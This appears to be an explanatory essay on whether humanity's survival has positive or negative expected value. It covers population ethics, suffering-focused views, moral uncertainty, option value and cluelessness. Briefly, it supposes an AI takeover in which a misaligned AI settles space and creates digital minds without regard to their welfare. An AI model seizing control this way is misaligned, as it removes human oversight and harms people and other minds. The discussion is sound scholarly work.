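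- It might be wrong about what makes a life good. It could fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friendships or knowledge, when those matter, or with rich and varied lives, when only bliss matters.
- It might treat digital beings as property, or forbid the most valuable experiences in the way that most countries now forbid most recreational drugs.

They suggest that such flaws multiply rather than add up. In their simplest model, the future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so a future that does well on all but one factor can still lose nearly all its value. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth about 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48.

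The target is narrow even on many theories that cap how much value good things can add. Suppose a theory counts goods and bads separately, with an equally low limit on each, and a common-sense utopia around one star would get at least halfway to the limit on goods. Then one star system's worth of bad things would get at least halfway to the limit on bads. A civilisation spread across the whole reachable universe could easily contain that much bad, and no amount of extra good could make up for it, because the goods would already be near their limit.

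A very good future could be likely even if few possible futures are very good, because people may aim for one. As Forethought observes, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim at making them. Future people might also reach very good outcomes by trading with one another. If most people want only a pleasant Milky Way, and a minority wants to fill the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible, both groups can get nearly everything they want. Such arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, given survival. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put it at less than 1% of what it might be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5 to 10%.

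### Falling short and being negative

All of those estimates are above zero. A future worth 0.01 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale has lost 99% of the possible value but is still better than extinction. The common-sense utopia may lose far more than that on some theories, yet hardly anyone in it suffers. MacAskill (2025) explains that *Better Futures*, the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, generally focuses on improving good futures rather than avoiding ones that are bad on balance.

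The five-factor model can't produce a future of negative value, because a product of positive numbers is always positive. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake because humanity could easily produce such futures. If one factor is the average welfare of future beings, and it can take any value from −1 to 1, the future's expected value is exactly zero. If welfare can range from −0.5 to 1, the expected value is about +0.016, and if it can range from −1 to 0.5, it is about −0.016. The other four factors change the size of the result but never its sign. Letting every factor go below zero wouldn't work, because two negative factors would multiply to make a good future.

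Still, if the target is narrow, most futures are less good, so a smaller risk of a terrible one is enough to make the expected value negative. Suppose that, given survival, the future will be either decent or terrible, and that a terrible future is worth −1. If a decent future is worth 0.5, the expected value is negative only when the chance of a terrible future is above one in three. If a decent future is worth just 0.05, any chance above about 4.8% is enough.

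On some theories of value, there is a limit to how much good things can add but no limit to how much bad things can subtract. A large enough civilisation would then be bad on balance even if only a tiny share of it were bad. Forethought thinks that the future will probably be negative on such theories if threats that people carry out take up even a small but meaningful fraction of resources.

### Scoring the arguments

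In 2022, one researcher tried to combine all these considerations by listing 23 arguments about the value of humanity's expansion into space. Six, including past progress and good intentions, favored a positive expected value. Six others, including past harms and threats, favored a negative one, and the remaining eleven could count either way. He scored how strongly each argument supported a positive or negative answer, then combined the scores in various ways, using both his own estimates and other people's. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. It was almost never highly positive.

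These percentages describe how often different ways of combining subjective scores gave a negative total, so they don't imply a 70% chance that the future will be bad. The choice of method can easily change the answer. Suppose three arguments each score +2 and a fourth scores −5. Adding the scores gives +1. But if each extra point means that an argument is ten times as weighty, the three positive arguments have a combined weight of 300, against 100,000 for the negative one.

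The total also depends on how the arguments are listed, because many of them overlap and splitting one into two may count the same evidence twice. The researcher tried to correct for this by dividing shared evidence between the arguments it supported, and he warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. The scores also reflect only how convincing each argument is, not how much value is at stake if it is right. A weak argument for an enormous amount of suffering could affect the expected value more than a strong argument for a modest amount of happiness.

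The exercise is more useful for locating disagreements, because two people who score the same list can see whether they differ about, say, how common threats will be or how much suffering counts against happiness. It also gives some support to the researcher's conclusion that the expected value isn't highly positive, since nearly every method he tried gave that result. But the methods all started from the same list and the same kind of guesswork, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

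## How much suffering outweighs happiness

Two people can agree on every forecast about the future and still disagree about whether its value is positive or negative. Suppose both expect 99 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If happiness and suffering count equally, those hundred units have a net value of 99 − 1 = 98. If suffering counts 100 times as much, the net value is 99 − 100 = −1. If new happy lives count for nothing, only the suffering counts, and the net value is again −1. Risk aversion doesn't explain this disagreement, which would remain even if the 99-to-1 future were certain.

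Althaus (2018), in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, calls the forecast the E-ratio and the moral judgement the N-ratio. The E-ratio is how much good someone expects for each unit of bad, here 99 to 1. The N-ratio is how much more important they think it is to reduce bad things than to increase good ones. The future is good on balance if the E-ratio is higher than the N-ratio. To measure someone's N-ratio, Althaus would ask them to imagine a world with 100 people in extreme suffering and X people in a utopia, and to name the smallest X that would make the world worth creating. An answer of 10,000 suggests an N-ratio of 100 to 1. But the answer may depend on the kind of suffering. Someone might want many years of flourishing to make up for a minute of torture, but only an hour to make up for a week of depression.

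The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that psychologists who studied the public's intuitions generally found only a weak asymmetry between happiness and suffering. If suffering counted two or three times as much as happiness, a future with 99 units of happiness and 1 of suffering would still have a value of +97 or +96.

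These sums also need a common unit. In a short video, Benthamite describes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that happiness and suffering have no natural units, so it is unclear what it means to count one twice as much as the other. Benthamite replies that we could imagine making the happiest possible brain from a fixed number of particles, calling its happiness one unit, and making a suffering brain from the same number. This gives us a scale but leaves some of the disagreement unclear, because one person might think the suffering brain feels more intensely than the happy one, while another might think they feel equally intensely but suffering matters more.

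### Whole lives and single moments

Some asymmetric views give extra weight to bad lives, and others to moments of suffering wherever they occur. Suppose the 99-to-1 future consists of 99 happy lives, each worth +1, and one miserable life worth −1. If the same total happiness and suffering were spread evenly across all hundred lives, each would contain a lot of happiness and a little suffering, and none would be bad.

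| View | What it holds | 99 happy lives, one miserable | Suffering spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Happiness and suffering cancel out | Good | Good |
| Procreation asymmetry | New bad lives make the world worse; new good lives make it neither better nor worse | Bad, given a further premise | Neither good nor bad |
| Benatar's argument | Any life with some suffering is worse for the person than never existing | Bad | Bad |
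| Negative utilitarianism | The outcome with more suffering is worse | Bad | Bad |
| Lexical view | No amount of happiness makes up for a terrible enough life | Bad if the miserable life is terrible enough | Can be good |

### The procreation asymmetry

The best argument for the procreation asymmetry is that it fits ordinary judgements about having children well. If a couple knew their child would live in constant agony, they would have a strong reason not to conceive it. But few people think a couple must have a child because it would be happy.

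*The asymmetry and the far future* works out what the view implies for later generations if bad lives add up and count equally whenever they occur. A long future will almost certainly contain an enormous number of bad lives, and on this view good lives don't offset them, so the future is astronomically bad even if it goes as optimists predict. The author finds the asymmetry very implausible and thinks this result counts against it.

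Mogensen argues that the result doesn't follow from the asymmetry alone. It also requires the assumption that something bad plus something neutral is always bad, which defenders of the asymmetry have reason to reject. Compare three worlds:

- In world A, Ada lives alone with a welfare of 5.
- In world B, Ada has 5, and Ben and Carl exist with 1 each.
- In world C, Ada has 5, Ben has −1 and Carl has 5.

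World C seems better than world B, since Carl gains more than Ben loses. According to the asymmetry, A isn't better than B, because B only adds two good lives. But if A were better than C, and C is better than B, then A would be better than B. So A isn't better than C, even though C adds a bad life as well as a good one. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because adding good lives can cancel out something bad.

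On this view, adding a good life can also cancel out a benefit to someone else. Suppose that Ada's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Ben comes into existence with 1. It would be better if both had 5, since welfare would be more equal and the total would be higher. But a world where both have 5 isn't better than one where Ada lives alone with 5, because it only adds a good life. So Ada's gain, together with Ben's good life, isn't an improvement either. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore avoid calling the 99-to-1 future bad, but will find it hard to call any future good, and survival may turn out to be neither better nor worse than extinction.

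### Benatar's argument against starting lives

Benatar applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He claims that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to benefit from it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. On this view, a person's pains are a disadvantage compared with never existing, but their pleasures are no advantage. Since every real life contains some pain, he concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. His main argument for these claims is that they would explain why people have a duty not to create miserable children but no duty to create happy ones.

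Mogensen finds the same gap here. Benatar accepts that a life with two periods of mild pleasure, worth 1 each, and no pain is no worse than never existing. Most people would prefer a life with one wonderful period, worth 5, and one mildly painful period, worth −1. If this second life is better than the first, it can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would apparently have to say that pain is never worth going through for greater happiness later. That would rule out training for a race or having an operation in order to enjoy life more.

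### Negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism goes beyond the procreation asymmetry because it also disregards the happiness of people who already exist, except perhaps as a tie-breaker. It rests on the idea that someone in agony needs help, while someone who is content but could be happier may need nothing. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the philosopher Clark Wolf accepts that happiness is good in itself but denies that it can cancel out suffering. Knutsson goes further, holding that positive welfare doesn't exist and that the best possible population size is zero.

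The best-known objection to negative utilitarianism, from R. N. Smart in 1958, involves a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Everyone would suffer at least a little if they went on living, so the theory implies that the world would be better if someone used the weapon. Mogensen points out that it would have to kill every being that can suffer, since total suffering might not fall if only humans died. The objection is still powerful, because the theory implies that a single pinprick would make an otherwise perfect world worse than an empty one. Ord writes in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* that, as far as he knows, no mainstream philosopher has ever supported the theory.

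Defenders of negative utilitarianism reply that classical utilitarianism, which combines the total view with a duty to bring about the best outcome, has similar problems. It seems to recommend painlessly killing everyone if happier beings would take their place. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, even Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, concedes that many common objections to it have counterparts against classical utilitarianism. This reply is weaker against the pinprick objection, because the total view lets enough happiness make up for a pinprick.

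### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

Lexical views avoid the pinprick problem by reserving special treatment for extreme suffering. On the version that Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, examines, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes the world worse, however many good lives come with it. Mogensen derives this from two premises that many people would accept:

1. Some number of tortured lives, say a million, is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living.
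2. However many good lives are added to the world, adding enough lives that are almost worth living along with them makes the overall change bad.

If a million tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones, a single tortured life must be too. Otherwise one tortured life would be no worse than some number k of slightly bad lives, and a million tortured lives would be no worse than a million times k slightly bad lives. For any number of good lives, some number of slightly bad lives outweighs them. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

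The proof assumes that any two populations are comparable, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that whether a change is an improvement doesn't depend on people it doesn't affect. Mogensen thinks comparability is the most plausible assumption to give up. Without it, the argument still shows that some fixed number of tortured lives outweighs any number of good ones.

Some people find the conclusion plausible in its own right because of Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on one child's misery. Mogensen thinks readers react mainly to the wrong the citizens do to the child. He imagines a different case, in which the child lives in a distant country and the city's happiness no longer depends on her misery. In that case, he doesn't think the happiness is too small to justify letting her misery continue, even if ending it would mean destroying the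 city's happiness.

The main objection is that lexical views make the future bad almost automatically. A long future will almost certainly contain at least one life terrible enough to cross the threshold, unless the threshold is so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it. Another problem is where to put the threshold. *against negative utilitarianism* gives the example of scalding water that cools until the pain gradually shrinks to a slight inconvenience. At some point, a tiny drop in temperature would have to turn suffering that outweighs any number of milder pains into one of those milder pains.

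Someone who rejects the conclusion must also reject a premise. Rejecting the premise about torture means accepting that a large enough number of lives that are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion long lives of unrelieved agony. Rejecting the premise about good lives means accepting that some lives are so good that they outweigh any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes a version of the total view with this implication. It gives each life one score for higher goods and another for ordinary pleasures and pains, and uses the second only to break ties. On that view, the best human lives might outweigh any number of broiler chickens' lives, provided the chickens' lives are only slightly bad.

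### The total view and its critics

The case for the total view starts from the idea that a universe full of flourishing people is better than an empty one. If a happy life is good for the person who lives it, it is hard to see why creating it would add no value to the world. The examples with Ada and Ben show that treating good lives as neutral also lets them cancel out real gains and losses. And people accept some pain in their own lives for greater happiness, so anyone who rejects every such trade between lives needs to explain the difference. One possible explanation is that within one life, the person who suffers is also the person who gains.

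Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely on the total view when they infer from people's mostly pleasant emotions that human welfare is positive. A critic objected in 2021 that they assume happiness and suffering cancel one for one, both in this inference and in their argument about what future agents will want. If happiness can't make up for the worst suffering, the result may be bad even if those agents create far more happiness than suffering.

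The critic's main argument against the total view is the "very repugnant conclusion", which compares two worlds. In the first, ten billion people have wonderful lives, each worth +100, for a total of 10¹². In the second, 100 billion people live in nothing but agony, each at −100, while 1.2 × 10¹⁵ others have lives barely worth living, each at +0.01. The second world's total is −10¹³ + 1.2 × 10¹³, or 2 × 10¹², so on the total view it is twice as good. Counting bad lives 100 times as much doesn't remove the problem, because the second world is again better if it has slightly more than 10¹⁷ barely good lives. The critic therefore favours lexical views over moderate ones. Giving special status to very intense happiness doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the barely good lives could each contain intense joy and almost as much agony.

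Defenders of the total view often say that these intuitions come from our inability to imagine very large numbers. The critic answers that intuitions on the other side may be biased too. Evolution favours creatures that think life is worth its pains, and many of the pleasures people accept suffering for are valuable partly because they relieve other suffering.

The critic concedes that every consistent theory has to give up some principle that seems very hard to deny, and reasonably concludes that people should be seriously uncertain. The total view's very repugnant conclusion is very hard to accept, but so is a theory on which one terrible life outweighs any number of wonderful ones.

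### Being unsure which view is right

One way to deal with this uncertainty is to calculate a future's expected moral value by multiplying its value on each view by one's credence in that view and adding up the results. Greaves and Ord show in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that this method increasingly favours the total view and critical-level views as the number of lives at stake grows, even for someone with little credence in them. Average utilitarianism, for example, has less influence when populations are large because it ranks outcomes by average welfare, which barely changes when one person is added to a population of a trillion. Adding that person changes total welfare as much as it would in a village.

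Their result doesn't settle whether the future's expected value is positive or negative. On critical-level views, a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some level c, so the 99 happy lives and one miserable life are worth 98 − 100c, which is negative if c is above 0.98. Rozendal (2019) adds, in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, that the stakes also keep rising with population size on many asymmetric views, so the total view doesn't automatically outweigh them.

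Rozendal gives the example of a future with 10²¹ happy lives, each worth +1,000, and half as many miserable lives, each worth −1,000. On the total view it is worth +5 × 10²³. On a view that gives bad lives ten times the weight of good ones, it is bad. To combine the two verdicts, we need to know how a unit of value on one view compares with a unit on the other. The ten-times view might give bad lives the same weight as the total view does and good lives a tenth of it. Or it might give good lives the same weight and bad lives ten times as much. For someone with 50% credence in each view, the choice changes the sign:

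| What counts the same on both views | Total view | Ten-times view | Expected moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bad life | +5 × 10²³ | −4 × 10²³ | +0.5 × 10²³ |
| A good life | +5 × 10²³ | −40 × 10²³ | −17.5 × 10²³ |

If bad lives count the same on both views, the future needs about 1.8 units of happiness for each unit of suffering to be good on balance. If good lives count the same instead, it needs 5.5. Rozendal thinks that holding the value of bad lives fixed unfairly favours the total view, because someone with 50% credence in that view would then always give happiness at least half the weight of suffering, however extreme the other view was.

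Holding the value of good lives fixed favours extreme views instead. Suppose someone has 99% credence in the total view and 1% in a view on which suffering counts 10,000 times as much. The 99-to-1 future is then worth about −2 with good lives fixed, compared with about +97 with bad lives fixed. Lexical views make the problem worse because they give extreme suffering infinite weight, so even a one-in-a-billion credence in such a view would decide the matter. The critic of Brauner and Grosse-Holz doesn't accept that result either, and notes that most consequentialists wouldn't let a tiny credence in absolute moral prohibitions settle all their decisions.

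With either method, shifting credence from the total view to asymmetric views lowers the estimate. Hardly anyone defends the reverse asymmetry, on which happiness counts for more than an equal amount of suffering, so little offsets this reduction.

Another approach rescales the views so that each one's values are equally spread out across the options (equal variance). Rozendal notes that this is hard to do if the options include every possible future, because the spread depends on how likely each future is. Mogensen explains that if the only options are survival and extinction, both views have equal stakes, so the one with the higher credence determines which option is better. For example, if someone has 60% credence that suffering counts 100 times as much as happiness and 40% credence in the total view, the 99-to-1 future is worth about +39 when the views are scaled to agree on the value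 of either good or bad lives. It is worse than extinction when they are scaled to have equal variance.

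## What a negative estimate would recommend

Someone who expects enough suffering, or gives it enough weight, will conclude that human survival is worse in expectation than extinction. It doesn't follow that they should want less done to prevent extinction, let alone try to cause it, because their actions also affect how good the future is if humanity survives, and extinction might leave behind something worse than humanity.

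### Improving the future under either sign

In the example with three outcomes, the good future is worth +10 and the bad one −x. Suppose an optimist sets x at 10 and a pessimist sets it at 20. The table shows what each thinks of two acts that move one percentage point of probability.

| | Optimist (x = 10) | Pessimist (x = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value given survival | +2.5 | −1.25 |
| One point from extinction to survival | +0.025 | −0.0125 |
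| One point from the bad future to the good one | +0.20 | +0.30 |

They disagree about preventing extinction, but both want to make the bad future less likely, and the pessimist has more to gain from it. For the pessimist, moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one gains 0.30, which is 24 times the 0.0125 lost by moving a point from extinction to survival.

Many real projects do some of both. The pessimist should still welcome a project that moves one point from extinction to survival if it also moves more than about 0.04 points from the bad future to the good one. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think efforts to reduce extinction risk often have this kind of side effect. Much of the risk comes from technologies that a single group could misuse, so reducing it takes international coordination, which also makes wars and arms races less likely. They expect these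 side effects to be smaller and less certain when a project aims narrowly at one risk.

### Multiplying survival by quality

MacAskill and his co-author Philip Trammell write the model that multiplies survival by quality as

expected value of the future ≈ S × F.

S is the probability of survival, meaning that no event this century locks in a future of roughly zero value. F is the future's expected value given survival, as a share of the best feasible value.

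With S at 80% and F at 10%, the product is 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 0.10. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good, since 0.8 × 0.125 is also 0.10. A one-point increase in F is therefore worth eight times as much as a one-point increase in S. The ratio falls to 1.3 if S is 65% and F is 50%, and rises to 99 if S is 99% and F is 1%.

The *Better Futures* series leaves out negative futures only to keep its argument focused, as Moorhouse explains in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He and MacAskill don't think such futures are very unlikely or should be ignored.

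The formula also works when F is negative, and raising F helps whatever its sign. If S is 80% and F is −5%, their product is −0.04. Making survival certain would lower the product to −0.05, while raising F by 2.5 points would raise it to −0.02.

None of this shows that anyone knows how to raise F. A government or foundation can cut pandemic risk on its own by stockpiling protective equipment. Deciding what rights digital minds should have, or who may use resources beyond the Solar System, requires laws and often treaties, and people alive now may resist changes that leave them worse off. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel out.

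Pessimists would presumably try to raise F by preventing the worst futures. MacAskill estimates that suffering should count for about four to ten times as much as happiness. Though far from certain, he still suspects that making good futures better is usually the higher priority, partly because reliable ways to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale are hard to find.

The two factors can also be linked so that averting a catastrophe is bad even though the future is good in expectation. A modified version of Forethought's example of the well-run and badly run worlds, with catastrophe risks of 2% and 38%, shows how. Suppose the well-run world's future is worth 22% of the best feasible one and the badly run world's is worth −2%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average is 10%. But someone who has just averted a catastrophe should be 95% sure that they live in the badly run world,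 so the future they have saved is worth 0.95 × (−2%) + 0.05 × 22%, or −0.8%. MacAskill and Trammell accept that averting a catastrophe could be bad in this way on some moral views.

### What might replace humanity

The value of extinction depends partly on whether another species from Earth, or extraterrestrials, would settle the space that humanity would have used.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine two people. Ana believes that it would be bad in expectation for humanity's descendants to settle space, and Chris believes that it would be good. Suppose that any replacement would do worse than humanity. Ana must then count extinction as bad too, which makes survival look less bad. This gives Chris more reason to want humanity to survive if the replacement would be bad, but less reason if it would be good but less so than humanity.

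In their derivation, V is the amount of good that humanity's descendants would create and D the amount of bad. A replacement appears with probability p. Its good and bad add up to a times humanity's total, and its ratio of good to bad is r times humanity's ratio. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume that a and r are at most 1. The expected value of extinction is then

p × a × (V + D) × (rV/D − 1) ÷ (rV/D + 1).

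Its sign depends on whether rV/D is above 1. For a pessimist, V/D is already below 1, so the replacement's future must be bad too. Setting p, a and r to 0.5 gives these results for one pessimist and two optimists.

| Humanity's future | Value of survival if nothing replaces humanity | Expected value of extinction with possible replacement | Value of survival compared with that |
|---|---|---|---|
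| 40 good, 60 bad | −20 | −12.5 | −7.5 |
| 60 good, 40 bad | +20 | −3.6 | +23.6 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | +60 | +8.3 | +51.7 |

The pessimist's estimate moves furthest, in favour of survival, but remains negative. It would turn positive only if the replacement's future were more than 1/p times as bad as humanity's. With p at 0.5, that means more than twice as bad, but here it is only 1.25 times as bad. In the three-outcome example with x at 20, a replacement with a 50% chance of appearing would have to be worth less than −2.5 for survival to be the better prospect.

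Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect humanity's descendants to do better than a replacement because the values we would hold on reflection probably depend partly on human culture and the human brain. Several readers of an early draft disagreed, saying they expected their own considered values not to depend on anything specifically human.

There is very little evidence, because humanity is the only technological civilisation anyone has observed. Its record is mixed, since its moral circle has widened but it also practises factory farming. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that intelligent ants might coordinate better than humans and so be less likely to lose control of their AI. Still, a pessimist can think extinction has negative expected value without believing that humans are better than the alternatives. In the first row of the table, it does unless r is above 1.5. A more common objection is that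 the replacement might come too late to settle much of space, or have values so alien that it creates little we would call good or bad. In either case a would be small, and so would the shift towards survival.

Extinction caused by AI is a special case, because the AI could itself replace humanity. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that an AI with goals unlike ours would probably settle space, and might create vast numbers of digital minds as tools without caring how they felt. So a pessimist who expects an empty universe after a pandemic can't expect one after an AI takeover. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a future shaped by human values would be better on nearly all moral views, but the critic who replied to them in 2021 tentatively thought that an AI with other goals might cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Rozendal points out that AI could lead to futures much better or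 much worse than extinction, and concludes that we have reason to care about aligning it with human values under practically every ethical theory.

Pessimists may also want humanity to survive so that it can relieve suffering that would exist anyway. The philosopher David Pearce, whom Brauner and Grosse-Holz quote, argues that only humans or their successors could end the cruelties of the living world. Brauner and Grosse-Holz extend this idea to the rest of the universe, using figures they call wild guesses. They give a 20% chance that the universe is already full of beings or things that matter morally, and suppose that altruists would then spend a quarter of their resources relieving what is bad there. If altruists have 40 times the resources of agents with opposed preferences, about 4.9% of their combined resources would go to relieving suffering and 2.4% to creating it.

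The result depends on the 40-to-1 ratio. The 2021 critic thought 10 to 1 was the most anyone could assume, since people who set out to spread life would often spread suffering with it. At 10 to 1, about 4.5% of the resources relieve suffering and 9.1% create it. The two amounts are equal at 20 to 1, and nobody can estimate the ratio closely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

### Leaving the decision to wiser descendants

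Another argument for survival is that people who are unsure about the future's value should keep their options open. If humanity survives, later generations may understand ethics and the universe better than we do, and they can decline to settle space if they find that it would be bad. Extinction would eliminate this option value, which is the extra value of being able to choose later with better information.

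A correctly calculated expected value already includes option value, so adding it separately would count it twice. Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss it on its own because it is easy to overlook. They modelled a case in which the 90% confidence interval for the future's value ran from −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, and found that the option of not settling space was worth 0.07. That would turn an estimate of −0.05 positive but make little difference to one of −0.5.

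The figure is small because the option is useful only if future agents decide better than we would and then act on their decision. They would have to want the right things, understand what settling space would be like, and resist the economic rewards of settling it anyway. They would also have to stop everyone else, since a single group could undo the decision by launching its own settlers. Once settlers had spread widely, calling them back might be impossible.

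Rozendal sums up these requirements as ability and motivation. Future people can use the option only if they can change course and want to do so when the future looks bad. But a civilisation that is powerful, coordinated and altruistic enough to give up space for moral reasons would probably have created a good future there. The futures that pessimists fear are mostly those in which powerful agents are indifferent, malicious or unable to cooperate. Such agents wouldn't use the option, so option value is missing in the futures where it is most needed.

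Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate this with four equally likely cases. The agents in charge are either indifferent or good, and the correct moral view either focuses on suffering or also values happiness. The numbers are the value of settling space in each case.

| | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| The suffering-focused view is correct | −100 | −10 |
| The balanced view is correct | −5 | +100 |

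The average is −3.75. Good agents who discovered that the suffering-focused view was correct would stay at home, which changes −10 to 0 and raises the average to −1.25. The option to stay at home is therefore worth 2.5. Avoiding the −100 outcome would add 25, but the agents in that case don't care.

How much weight pessimists should give to option value depends on why they are pessimistic. Those who are unsure how much suffering matters, but trust future people to work it out and act on the answer, have a good reason to leave the decision to them, while those who expect future people not to care have almost no reason to do so.

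### Why pessimists reject causing harm

A pessimist could think extinction would be better than survival, and decline to work on preventing it, but still see no reason to make it more likely. Some writers who give suffering the most weight take this position. Brauner and Grosse-Holz report that Lukas Gloor considers most efforts to reduce extinction risk, apart from work on AI alignment, unpromising from a perspective focused on suffering. Brian Tomasik no longer supports efforts to reduce extinction risks from sources other than AI, and advises working on projects that more clearly reduce suffering. Pearce doesn't think it "ethically fruitful to contemplate destroying human civilisation".

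One reason is the damage done by catastrophes that fall short of extinction. A war or an epidemic is far more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. The survivors might live under harsher governments, abandon recent social progress, or race one another to build dangerous technology. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that the long-term benefit of preventing such catastrophes is about half that of preventing extinction. The researcher Paul Christiano is less worried, and thinks a civilisation that collapsed and was rebuilt would recover most of its potential to do good.

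Rozendal doesn't expect a collapse followed by recovery to be clearly better or worse than the present course, but he thinks disruption without collapse would very probably make the future worse, because a random change to a fairly stable world is more likely to harm it than to improve it. How much this matters to a pessimist depends on how often a given kind of disaster would disrupt the world without ending it.

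In the example with x at 20, suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 99% chance of causing disruption. The pessimist should want to prevent it if disruption makes the bad future more likely, and the good one less likely, by more than about 0.04 percentage points. If extinction and disruption were equally likely, the threshold would be about 4 percentage points. Rozendal doesn't know which case is more realistic, and says that asymmetric views might not favour reducing extinction risk if disruption isn't much more likely than extinction.

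Uncertainty about the estimate is another reason. Suppose someone has 60% credence that x is 20 and 40% credence that it is 10. They think survival is probably worse than extinction, yet its expected value is 0.6 × (−1.25) + 0.4 × 2.5, or +0.25. Acting only on the more likely view would be a mistake by their own credences, and after an extinction nobody would be left to correct it.

If pessimists spend money making survival less likely and optimists spend the same amount making it more likely, their efforts may cancel out. Rozendal recommends what Ord calls moral trade, in which both groups set aside their disagreement and spend their money on something they both value. The optimist and the pessimist in the example could both work to shift probability from the bad future to the good one, which each values far more than a change in the chance of survival. Violence would destroy any chance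 of such cooperation. The 2021 critic adds that it would also discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering.

These reasons all concern consequences, and most people accept moral limits on what anyone may do to bring about good ones. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. MacAskill similarly says of his own project that caring how the future goes doesn't commit anyone to pursuing the best outcome by whatever means, and that special obligations to people alive now generally favour survival. Anyone who accepts a constraint against killing has a reason not to cause a catastrophe even if the pessimist's estimate is correct. The same constraint applies to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's argument that risk aversion can favour extinction.

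## Whether anyone can know the sign

The optimist and the pessimist in the last section disagree about how bad a bad future would be, but both put numbers on the possibilities. Those numbers may be unjustified. Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" to mean having no adequate grounds for judging which of two options has the better overall consequences. If everyone is clueless about whether survival is better than extinction, neither optimism nor pessimism is justified, and people have to decide what to do without relying on either.

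### Simple and complex cluelessness

Every act has countless effects that nobody can foresee. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of moving a hand to the left. This could disturb the air and eventually cause a hurricane in Bangladesh that leaves many people homeless, which sparks an uprising that ends in democratic reform. But keeping the hand still could have the same effects. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Since there is no reason to expect such effects from one act rather than the other, she thinks we can treat them as equally likely either way and ignore them.

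In cases of complex cluelessness, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, the arguments that the world has too many people do not mirror the arguments that it has too few. Greaves sees no plausible principle that would require equal credence in two claims just because the arguments are inconclusive. In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim (2019) rejects her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness and argues that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she allows.

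Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) extends the problem to a choice that looks easy. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) retells his example of a donor choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a life for a few thousand dollars, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The malaria charity seems far better, but saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up economic development, or use up resources and make governments less stable. These later effects together matter much more than the immediate ones, and the donor can't tell whether they are good or bad on balance. Someone who cares only about total consequences therefore seems to have no grounds for preferring either charity.

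Kollin and colleagues illustrate this with numbers. They value the child's life at 10, the wish at 1, and the future at −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. If the donor funds the wish, the probability that resources run out is 0.3, and the expected total is 6. If the donor funds malaria nets, that probability could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, so the expected total ranges from 15 down to −60. The nets are better only if the probability is below 0.36, and the donor has no grounds for judging whether it is.

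The sign of the future's value also looks like a complex case. People mostly aim at good things, which is a reason for optimism, but they may also create powerless beings whose suffering they ignore. These considerations aren't symmetric, unlike the possible good and bad effects of moving a hand.

### What forecasting records show

People might be able to weigh such considerations if they could reliably predict the far future, but the available evidence, which comes from much shorter forecasts, is discouraging. Kruus quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored experts' political and economic predictions for twenty years and found that their accuracy fell towards chance about five years out. Tetlock saw no evidence that anyone could predict such matters ten years ahead, beyond the very obvious.

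Kruus finds similar limits in other fields. Granger and Jeon concluded in 2007 that forecasting even 30 years ahead is extremely difficult, because trends change. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* forecasts only two years ahead. Population is easier to predict than most things, but some demographers still advise against projections beyond about 30 years.

More recent work concerns "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. A 2021 study by Karvetski found that their forecasts a year before an event had about twice the error of those they made just before it. By 2023, nobody had measured their accuracy over long periods, although Tetlock and colleagues had found a notable drop in the accuracy of combined expert forecasts over 25 years. Kruus expects superforecasters to do no better than chance well within a century if the one-year trend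 roughly continues. This estimate extends a one-year trend over decades, even though it is part of an argument against extending trends.

Kruus also borrows an argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. The course of history depends heavily on what people learn, and nobody can predict future knowledge, because anyone who could predict it would already have it. This is a good reason not to predict particular discoveries, but it less clearly prevents us from predicting whether most future lives will be good.

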